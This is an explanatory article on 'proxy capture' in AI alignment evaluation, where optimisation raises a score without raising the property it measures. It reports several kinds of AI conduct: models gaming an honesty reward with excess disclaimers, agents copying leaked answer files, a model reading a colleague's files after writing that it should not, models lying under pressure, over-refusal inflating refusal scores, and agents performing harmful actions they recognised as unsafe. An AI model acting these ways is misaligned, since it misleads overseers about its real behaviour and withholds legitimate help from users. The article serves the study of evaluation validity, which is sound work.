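# Proxy capture in AI evaluation: when a score comes apart from the alignment property it should measure

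## What proxy capture is

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. An alignment evaluation tests how far a system does so, for instance whether it tells the truth or refuses to help with a weapon. The trait evaluators want to measure is the *alignment property*. They cannot measure a property such as honesty directly, so they choose a measurable stand-in, the *proxy*. A *scorer* then turns each output into a number, the score. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a suite of automatic tests, a human rater, or a *judge model*, a second language model that grades by written instructions. Proxy capture has occurred when optimisation has raised the score through features that the scorer rewards but that are not part of the alignment property.

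Evaluators mostly know that their scores are stand-ins for what they want to measure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in August 2026 that evaluations like Petri, its automated auditing tool, are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, describes benchmark scores and training rewards in the same way. Each is a number that supports an inference about some target, and selecting or optimising for the number can expose a mismatch between it and the target. An inference that was sound when someone checked it can fail after further tuning.

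### An honesty judge

Suppose a developer wants a model to be honest about what it does and does not know. Experts could read every answer, but they are slow and expensive, so a judge model passes or fails each one. Nobody has noticed that the judge rewards stock phrases of uncertainty ("I could be mistaken", "as far as I can tell") whether or not the model is uncertain. Of the first 100 answers, the judge passes 50, and experts confirm 45 of those as honest. The developer then tunes the model for a higher score. The judge passes 80 of the next 100 answers, but experts still confirm only 45 of those 80 as honest.

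| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passes, out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Passed answers the experts confirm | 45 | 45 |
| False passes | 5 | 35 |
| Share of passes the experts confirm | 90% | 56% |

The experts are the *independent measure* here, a costlier assessment that does not depend on the score. A *false pass* is an output that the scorer accepts and the independent measure rejects. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, selection, prompt revision or human choice favours high scores, and the example works the same way whichever of these the developer used. (Assume too that the judge never fails an honest answer, so that 45 in 100 is the true rate both times.)

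The numbers are invented, but people who run such loops have seen this pattern. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic loop that rewrote the instructions of an agent for legal document review and kept the versions that scored well. One judge compared the agent's stated reasons with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain key words. The loop produced an instruction to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those words. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. This is one engineer's field report, based on small test suites and single runs. Still, rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by one case at most, so chance is unlikely to explain a jump that large.

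Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its Mythos Preview model, partly because the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The company gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how far the reward had diverged from the model's actual honesty.

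Phrases of doubt are a poor proxy for a model's uncertainty because a model can produce them without being uncertain. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that such phrases appear often in models' output and do not reliably track the models' underlying certainty. Judges can also err in the opposite direction from the example. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested several judge models, including GPT-4o, and found that all of them marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. Tuning against such a judge would presumably remove hedges, including honest ones. In both cases the judge responds to the wording instead of the content, so tuning can raise the score by changing the wording alone.

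### One output, or the whole measure

The definition applies at two levels. A *captured output* is a single output that scores higher than the property warrants because it exploits the scorer. Most of the 35 false passes after tuning are presumably captured outputs. The five from before tuning may be too, or they may be ordinary mistakes by the judge, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Showing that an output is captured requires evidence that exploiting the scorer raised its score, such as a verdict that flips when someone deletes the stock phrases and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

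A measure as a whole is captured when optimisation has left it unable to rank systems by the property. For example, suppose the judge passes 65 of a second model's answers and the experts confirm 60. Before the first model was tuned, the judge passed 50 of its answers and so ranked the two models correctly. After the tuning, the judge passes 80 of the first model's answers and ranks it higher, although the second model is more honest by 60 to 45. This is close to what Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call reward misspecification, where the proxy fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. In proxy capture, the ordering fails specifically because someone optimised for the score.

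Some outputs can be captured while the ranking remains usable. If the tuning had produced only five extra false passes, the first model would have scored 55 and stayed behind the second.

A simple quantity keeps track of the damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a framework paper, writes the proxy gap of a system π as

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π),

where Ĵ is the expected proxy score and J the expected true one. In the example the gap is 5 points before tuning and 35 after. Subtracting the starting gap leaves 30 points, which is the part that arrived with the optimisation. The calculation only makes sense when both numbers share a scale, as they do here, and Wahi recommends reporting J and Ĵ separately in any case. J is also an idealisation. Experts make mistakes, and a study that checks a score against them should say what they actually assessed.

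### Faults that look similar

Some wrong scores are harmless for ranking. If the score is always the true value plus a constant c, then every system moves up by the same amount and the order stays intact. A judge that wrongly passed exactly five answers in every hundred, for every model, would be of this sort. Tuning a model to please it would mean tuning for honesty, since nothing else could raise the score. (The constant still spoils absolute claims. A developer who promises that at least half of a model's answers are honest would be wrong at a score of 50 and a true value of 45.)

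A consistent bias can vary in size, though it is easy to mistake for a constant error. Wahi's field report describes a judge that gave code too much credit for tidy naming and clean structure. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it took, where the human expert gave 1. It gave another 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. The scores were always too high, but the size of the error depended on features of the code, and an optimiser can add more of those features.

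A model cannot learn to exploit random noise in a score. If a judge reverses some verdicts by chance, the extra passes don't come from any habit of the model, and they will tend to disappear when the same answers are scored again. Noise does mislead anyone who picks the highest-scoring system from a large field. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains this through auctions, where the winner is likely to have overestimated the item's value even if every bidder's estimate is unbiased. The winning system's excess score is then due to chance rather than anything it learned about the scorer.

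When a dishonest model gets a low score, that is plain poor performance and a sign that the evaluation works. A scorer can also give too low a score. Wahi's judge, for example, failed an agent for leaving a canonical phrase out of its explanation, even though the agent agreed with the human reviewer about a faulty contract clause. This was not proxy capture, because the output scored lower than it deserved. But the same sensitivity to wording produced the jump to 80.0%, so an evaluator who finds unfair failures of this kind has good reason to look for unfair passes.

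Leaked answers are the hardest of these faults to distinguish from proxy capture. In early runs, Wahi's agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, and they learned to find and copy the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47, while the same agent without file access scored 68.1%. Removing the files helped, but improving the scorer would not have, because it was already correctly matching answers to the key. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a flawed reward signal and an environment with too few constraints, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. The distinction is useful mainly because evaluators can use it to decide what to repair.

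### Why intent does not matter

The definition does not depend on what the model was trying to do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US standards institute, took the same position in a November 2025 page on models that cheat in evaluations. CAISI's account of cheating is not limited to breaches of explicit rules, and it does not depend on whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was out of bounds. Only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, because if a solution violates that intent, the evaluation may be measuring something other than what the evaluator thinks.

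An accident in one of Wahi's prototypes shows how little intent proxy capture needs. One model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without any ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for everything. A flat 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the prompt with no rubric as the winner. It would be a stretch to say that any part of the system was trying to cheat. Wahi's framework paper makes the general point that an optimiser need not represent the scorer's weakness, because keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate on it.

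Intent matters when the question is what a model is disposed to do. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this by giving agents hard assignments with an opportunity to cheat and recording which agents take it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had a protein-design task and access to a colleague's submitted designs. It wrote that it should not look at them, then read the file in its next action. That is informative about the model, and CAISI also treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue. But the honesty judge's score of 80 would be equally wrong if the tuned model were blameless.

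### Related terms

"Proxy capture" is not an established term. It does not appear in Wang and colleagues' list of names for reward hacking and closely related concepts (reward gaming, reward overoptimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation, reward tampering). The existing terms overlap considerably, and authors use them loosely, but most differ from proxy capture in some specific way.

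The oldest related term is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law describes a general tendency, which later writers have divided into four kinds. Proxy capture is one outcome of that tendency, and anyone who uses the term must name the feature that produced the undeserved score.

*Reward hacking* has an exact definition, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied. Take two reward functions, a true one and a proxy, and write J₁ and J₂ for the expected totals that a policy (a way of behaving) earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

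J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

For a proxy to be hackable, the two rewards must rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite ways, so a tie does not count. The rise from 50 passes to 80 while honesty stays at 45 is therefore not evidence of hackability by itself. The comparison with the second model is, because the first model has the higher score (80 against 65) but is less honest (45 against 60). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a rival definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which hacking occurs when a proxy initially correlates with the true reward but the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Honesty staying at 45 does not meet this definition either. Both definitions require a loss because they are meant to identify when optimising a proxy does harm. An evaluator has reason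 to use a weaker condition, since a report that honesty rose from 50 to 80 is false even if honesty never fell.

Informal usage is wider. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, has a category called "output style gaming" that fits the honesty judge almost exactly. In this category, the model raises its score through key words, formatting or length without improving the substance. The benchmark distinguishes this from passing an automatic check without a genuine solution and from altering the code that computes the reward.

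*Every Model Cheats* (2026) defines *specification gaming* as an agent meeting the letter of its objective but missing the intended result. Many authors treat the term as a synonym for reward hacking. It describes an agent's conduct, while proxy capture describes the condition of a score and can also arise when a developer merely picks the best-scoring of several finished models. *Proxy gaming* also describes conduct. Phan and colleagues use it as the heading for the line of research on brittle objectives, and the AI Safety Book, an online textbook, applies it to AI evaluators that other systems might exploit.

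*Proxy failure* is a broader term than proxy capture. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any divergence, complete or partial, of a proxy from its goal under the pressure of incentives or selection. In the paper's scheme, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward the agents under its influence. In colonial Hanoi, for example, the government wanted fewer rats and paid for rat tails, so residents cut off the tails and let the rats go, or bred more. The residents did this knowingly, but the scheme also covers cases where nobody intends anything, such as peacocks and signals in the brain. Proxy capture is roughly the part of proxy failure in which the score rose because of something the scorer wrongly rewards.

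*Value capture* has little in common with proxy capture because it is a change in what an agent cares about. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines it in three steps: an agent has rich or still unformed values, its surroundings offer a simplified and often numerical version of them, and that version comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning. Nguyen's example is a couple on holiday who skip the opera because it would add too few steps to their fitness trackers. A model that says "I could be mistaken" too often has not thereby changed its values, and it may not have any. Value capture is more likely to happen to the developer, if the team stops asking about honesty and starts asking about the score. On Nguyen's account, someone who uses a proxy but regularly checks it against the fuller aim is not captured.

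### Two hard cases

Suppose instead that the tuning had gone well, and the judge passes 80 answers, of which the experts confirm 75. Optimisation raised the score here too, and the judge still favours stock phrases. But most of the gain came from the answers becoming more honest, and the number of false passes stayed at five. The proxy worked as intended, and a definition that counted this case as capture would also count every successful use of a measure in training.

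Showing that a proxy leaves something out is not enough to establish proxy capture. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y alone, and resources limit x + y to 5. Maximising the proxy pushes x to its minimum, but it also maximises the true value, because each unit moved from x to y subtracts one point of true value and adds two. Skalse and colleagues show that a slightly larger omission can make a safe proxy dangerous. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone never ranks two behaviours in the opposite order to the true reward, but a reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

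Real results will often fall in between. If the judge passes 80 and the experts confirm 60, only half of the 30 extra passes reflect more honesty. Determining the degree of capture requires an independent measure taken both before and after.

The other hard case is a model that passes in a way nobody foresaw. Say the developer included questions too obscure for the model, expecting an honest one to admit ignorance. The model has a search tool, looks the answers up and cites where it found them. The judge passes these answers, and the experts would too. The passes are valid because nothing in the answers is dishonest. CAISI's phrase about the evaluator's intent therefore has to refer to the property the evaluator set out to measure, not the behaviour the evaluator expected. If that property had been the model's candour about the limits of its own memory, the same searches would have made the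 test invalid.

Phan and colleagues build their benchmark around this dependence on framing. An agent that consults an existing proof may be serving an ordinary request well, but the same act is cheating if the assignment is an interview that tests the agent's own ability. Small changes in wording can have a large effect. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which left unclear whether they could use a chess engine. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. Whether an unexpected pass is captured or earned depends on how the evaluators stated the property, and if they state it only after reading the outputs, they can argue almost any pass either way.

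## Stating the property and choosing what to measure

Evaluators who write the property down before they see any outputs can check an unexpected pass against it. The most useful form is a claim that states which system does what, in what setting, and how often. For example, the developer of the honesty judge might replace "The model is honest" with "In an ordinary chat, without tools, on at least 95% of factual questions, the model asserts only what it also asserts when nothing is at stake, and admits it when it has no stable answer." The sentence is clumsy, but an expert can check answers against it. The model that looked its answers up falls outside the claim, because the claim excludes tools.

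For safety properties, an evaluator must also decide whether to measure *capability*, which is what a model can do if it tries, or *propensity*, which is what it tends to do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as normative assessments of potential for harm, which depends on users and context as well as on the model. On that view, GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not design a weapon for anyone. Whether an evaluator should accept that verdict depends on whether the claim is about capability or propensity. GPT-5 has more dangerous capabilities than GPT-2 but may have safer propensities, and a single "safety" score doesn't show which of the two the evaluator measured.

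The next step is to list what the proxy leaves out. A judge that reads only finished answers can't see what the model believes, what true things it withheld, or how it behaves when honesty would put it at a disadvantage. For each item, the evaluator can ask whether a model could raise its score by changing that item alone. The stock phrases of doubt were one way to do this. If a model couldn't raise its score this way, the omission limits what the evaluator can claim but doesn't create an incentive for capture.

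### Four checks on a measure

In psychology, *construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Four checks help assess it.

A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover every important part of the property. A harmlessness test that contains only requests for weapon instructions lacks content validity, because a model could pass it and still help a stalker find someone's address.

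*Convergent validity* is the degree to which tests of the same property agree. For example, two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) should rank models in roughly the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested this on 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently. Among benchmarks that shared a refusal, safety detection or bias label, the correlations were often near zero or negative. The paper does not take this as proof that the benchmarks were badly constructed, because a safety concept may have several dimensions, and a model that does well on one may do poorly on another.

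Agreement between measures can also mislead. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 alignment behaviours and found an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours, with one factor explaining 60.2% of the variance. But all 37 measures used the same scenario pipeline and judge model, so some of the agreement may reflect that judge's scoring biases. Agreement is better evidence that tests measure the intended property when they have little else in common.

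A score has *discriminant validity* if it does not track things it should not measure. An honesty score that rises whenever a model learns more facts is suspect. A score has *predictive validity* if it forecasts behaviour in the setting that the claim names. If a model rarely sabotages code in a test, it should rarely do so in its users' repositories. Predictive validity is the hardest to check because the check needs data from deployment. Petrova and Burden leave it to future work and suggest using incident reports and user complaints as the comparison.

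*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark builders do any of this. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 benchmarks and coded each against the same list of questions. On a sample of 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately, chance-corrected agreement was a moderate 0.52, so the percentages are accurate to within a few points at best.

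About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 27% relied at least partly on convenient data. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This omission matters at ordinary sample sizes, because a model that passes 65 of 100 questions is only about one and a half standard errors ahead of one that passes 55.

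Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including its parts and what the definition excludes.
2. Measure it and nothing else.
3. Sample tasks that represent it.
4. State the limits of any reused dataset.
5. Prepare for contamination, meaning test items that leak into training data.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Argue explicitly that the measure is valid.

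The error analysis is probably the easiest of these to skip and the most useful for detecting proxy capture, because it can show whether failures correlate with something other than the property, such as answer length or format. The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out the in-house evaluations that developers use to support many of their safety claims.

### Does the score only follow capability?

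Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known discriminant check in AI safety in *Safetywashing*. They put 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as exams and reasoning puzzles, on a common scale. They then extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of results that varies most across the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. Finally, they computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between that score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

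| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.332 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
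| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.875 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model. *Safetywashing* is the paper's name for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

One of its examples shows how a metric can bring capability in unnoticed. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, which makes it a natural ingredient of honesty about uncertainty. A popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. If a(c) is the share of answers that are right when the model states confidence c, then

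Brier = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))].

Only the left-hand term measures calibration error. The other term shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time is worse calibrated, but gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Across language models, the correlation between better Brier scores and accuracy was 0.955. For the square root of the calibration term alone, it was 0.201.

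Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities does not show that a measure is good, since pure noise would also have one. The property may still be real when the correlation is high, because more capable models may actually have more of it. In that case, scaling will probably increase it, and safety researchers can spend their time elsewhere.

Later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers. That rating is an imperfect measure of capability, since it correlated with capability at 0.621 in the 2024 study, which used the site's earlier name. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found that the link between safety and capability depends on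 the metric and on which models are in the sample. One correlation with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty. The 2024 sample also covered a wide range of models, from half a billion parameters to a hundred times that or more. The same benchmarks might well show weaker correlations among today's leading models, which span a narrower range.

Petrova and Burden object to treating all alignment scores as disguised measures of capability. They argue that multiple-choice tests of ethical knowledge are weak evidence of how a model behaves under pressure, and they interpret MACHIAVELLI's negative correlation with capability as a sign that it measures something else. Their own 904 scenarios give models conflicting instructions and simulated tools, and escalate over several turns. Across 19 models, the general alignment factor from those scenarios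 had a correlation of 0.72 with a capability index, which leaves nearly half of the factor's variance unexplained.

The objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. A negative correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is independent of it. WMDP has the most negative correlation in the table because it tests dangerous knowledge and counts ignorance as safe. With only 19 models, a standard 95% interval around the correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The unexplained half of the variance could reflect a real difference in character, noise, or how much safety training each company did. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their general factor may partly be an artefact of developers applying similar training across many behaviours at once. A test of models under pressure therefore still needs its own discriminant check.

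### Honesty, worked through

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on which people commonly hold false beliefs, and a model scores by giving the true answer. A model that knows the truth but says something false gets the same mark as a model that shares the misconception. In early results, larger models did worse because they repeated human misconceptions more often, but still larger models later reversed the trend. Both changes could have happened without any change in how often the models lied.

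*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, separates inaccuracy from lying by first establishing what the model believes. The model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement as true.

| Belief | Statement | Scored for truth, as in TruthfulQA | Scored by MASK |
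|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Pass | Honest |
| True | False | Fail | Lie |
| False | The same false belief | Fail | Honest |
| False | True, against the belief | Pass | Lie |

Each MASK item starts from a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the proposition, for example by casting the model as a press officer. Separately, the evaluators ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief, and the item cannot count as a lie. A judge model only extracts the value each response asserts, and ordinary code compares the values. Of the 1,500 items, 500 are private so that overfitting to the public ones can be detected.

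Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of items. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 0.873) while honesty fell (−0.599). An evaluator using accuracy as a proxy for honesty would have ranked many of these models in the wrong order. Two further checks support the automatic labels. Hand labelling of 150 items agreed with them 86.4% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had told the truth, its answer matched the label in 83.6% of cases.

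MASK covers explicit falsehoods but not deception by silence. It does not check each item for intent to deceive, because the scenarios are supposed to create that intent. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. This definition is workable, but it leaves open what, if anything, the model believes in a fuller sense.

The honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, and evasion does not count as lying, so a model that changed the subject every time would score 100%. This is the score's most important omission for anyone who wants to optimise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, although no model was openly honest on more than 46% of items. At least 27% of its items therefore ended in evasion, refusal or no stable belief. Ren and colleagues report honest answers, evasions and lies separately, and a developer who trained a model on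 the single score would need to keep tracking all three.

### Refusal as a stand-in for harmlessness

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is easy to count and easy to raise, because a model that declines everything scores 100%. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, is the sign that the score has risen through indiscriminate refusal. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about which cleaning products not to mix. Before tuning, a model declines 70 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones. After tuning, it declines 95 and 40. Its score has risen by 25 points, but the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests has shrunk from 65 points to 55, so the model is now worse at telling them apart.

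Whether this is a failure depends on the written claim. If the claim is only that the model doesn't help with harm, a model that declines everything satisfies it, and over-refusal is a problem to measure separately. If the claim is that the model recognises harmful requests and declines those, over-refusal shows that much of the gain came from a general tendency to refuse. Developers usually mean the stronger claim, since a model that never helps is useless.

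*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a measured example of the same fault in a related task. R-Judge asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and a common metric for it is F1, which combines precision and recall on the unsafe class. A program that always gives the same answer scored 0.69, ahead of five of the 21 real models. If a share p of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 = 2p/(1 + p), and a score of 0.69 requires only about 53% of the records to be unsafe. False alarms lower precision, but F1 doesn't count safe records that are labelled correctly, so a program that labels every record unsafe can outrank models that can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

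Benchmarks for agents have a similar gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks as "safety-only". An agent that does nothing will do well on a benchmark that scores only safety. The remedy is to report refusals together with the resulting loss of usefulness. *EvalSafetyGap* did this for defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), recording the defences alongside their reported loss of usefulness.

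An agent can also refuse a request in words and still carry it out. According to the same taxonomy, agents in several benchmarks recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

### Can a questionnaire measure an agent's safety?

Many alignment tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) count ETHICS, SafetyBench and MACHIAVELLI among these tests.

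1. A questionnaire gives a bare language model a short description and scores the text that comes back.
2. For the result to bear on agents, the answers must carry over to the same model inside a *scaffold*, the software that supplies tools, memory and a stream of inputs. They call this scaffold-generalisation.
3. The result must also hold across the wide range of real situations in which the agent could do harm (situation-generalisation).
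4. The available evidence counts against scaffold-generalisation, and nobody has enough evidence for situation-generalisation.
5. So questionnaires lack construct validity as measures of how safe agents are.

Four differences between a model answering a question and an agent at work support the claim about scaffolds. The agent's inputs are long and messy, and nobody has marked the morally relevant fact for it. Its outputs are sequences of small actions instead of a choice among listed options. It gets feedback and adapts, and the scaffold prompts it to plan and remember. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that models often change their answers when only the wording of a question changes, and answers that unreliable can't be a valid measure.

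One study they cite found that a reasoning scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds change what a model can do, but it isn't evidence about whether the model would lie. Two other findings they cite are much more relevant. Models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests as agents, without any jailbreak. And after standard training from human feedback, a misaligned model behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

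Situation-generalisation is difficult to measure because rare failures matter. One catastrophic failure in ten thousand cases would change the assessment of an agent. A few drives are enough to show that a car is safe because it behaves similarly on other roads, but evaluators can't assume that an agent will behave similarly in new situations.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's prediction of what it would do can replace testing it in the situation only if the model knows its own behaviour and reports it truthfully. They accept that there is some evidence of such knowledge. Models trained on their own answers predict those answers better than other models do, and models trained to write insecure code can report the tendency. But these cases are much simpler than predicting how they would behave with unfamiliar tools over a long task.

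The best reply is that a questionnaire only has to rank models correctly, which a score with a constant error still does, and need not predict each action. The MASK study gives some support for this. It asked models to choose between outcomes, used the choices to estimate how much each model valued honest outcomes over dishonest ones, and found that models which valued honesty more tended to lie less under pressure. The correlation was about −0.52 with all items included. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young class this way of eliciting preferences as a questionnaire, so the result is evidence that a questionnaire can predict how models behave. However, the behavior it predicted was still text in a chat, and whether the result extends to agents remains untested.

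The evidence is less encouraging when judgement is tested against action. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared models' ability to recognise safe records in R-Judge with their safety on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out. Across 18 models the rank correlation was 0.02. With only seven models it had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. This is one pair of metrics, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves call the matter an open empirical question. Still, anyone who uses a questionnaire to vouch for an agent should have to show that its answers predict its actions.

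To meet it, they suggest training *model organisms*, models with a known bad propensity, and testing whether the assessment detects that propensity when the models are placed in various scaffolds. If it doesn't, researchers cannot claim that the assessment measures the propensity. Questionnaires may still be valid for narrower claims about models that only chat, provided that the answers stay consistent across situations. Realistic agent tests can also give misleading results, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

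### Which claims existing benchmarks can support

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, extend the worry from questionnaires to benchmarks in general. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S the scaffold and C the context, including users and oversight. If two clinics ran the same model, a test of the weights alone would give both the same result, even if one clinic passed on the model's first reply about a drug interaction and the other made it ask about allergies and current medication first.

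They distinguish four levels of evidence: the model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interaction with users over several turns, and the deployed system in its workflow. A claim should be limited to the level its evidence comes from. For example, TruthfulQA can support a claim about how often a model gives true answers to those questions, but not a claim that a medical assistant built on the model will tell doctors when it is unsure.

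Two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured), with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.87. No benchmark measured whether an output helps the user check it. Only τ-bench got even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model works. Four benchmarks examined interaction, but each covered a different part of it. For example, CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, and Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification. Realistic data alone did not make a benchmark measure interaction. WildBench, for example, draws on more than a million real conversations but scores single responses.

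This result depends on the choice of aspects. Vishwarupe and colleagues took them mostly from research on human–computer interaction, and they acknowledge that a rubric built around reward hacking would give a different audit. The corpus also leaves out MASK and AgentHarm, so the audit provides little evidence about tests of lying or of harmful agents. The audit's zeros show that these benchmarks don't support certain claims, not that the deployed systems are unsafe.

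A small experiment suggests that the missing measurements would matter. Researchers collected 180 transcripts from three models in four scaffolds. Coders who did not know which scaffold was used rated how well each output helped a user verify it. A scaffold designed to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every scaffold. A developer who validated that scaffold with Claude Opus 4.7 and then switched to GPT-4o would therefore lose the support for verification that the scaffold was meant to provide.

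## How optimisation separates the score from the property

A measure can pass every check of construct validity and still fail later, because evaluators run those checks on outputs that nobody has yet optimised for the score. To follow what optimisation does, take the two halves of the proxy gap separately. If R(x, y) is the true value of an output y to a prompt x, and R̂(x, y) is its score, then for a policy π

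J(π) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)].

The sign of *over-optimisation* is that the score Ĵ rises from one step to the next while quality J falls. Wahi treats this as a warning signal rather than a definition, because an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the score while quality stays flat. With the honesty judge, for example, tuning raised Ĵ from 50 to 80 but left J at 45.

### The four Goodhart effects

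*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

In the *regressional* effect, anyone who picks outputs for a high score also picks them for error in the score. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. An output that scores s then has an expected true value of

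s × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(error)).

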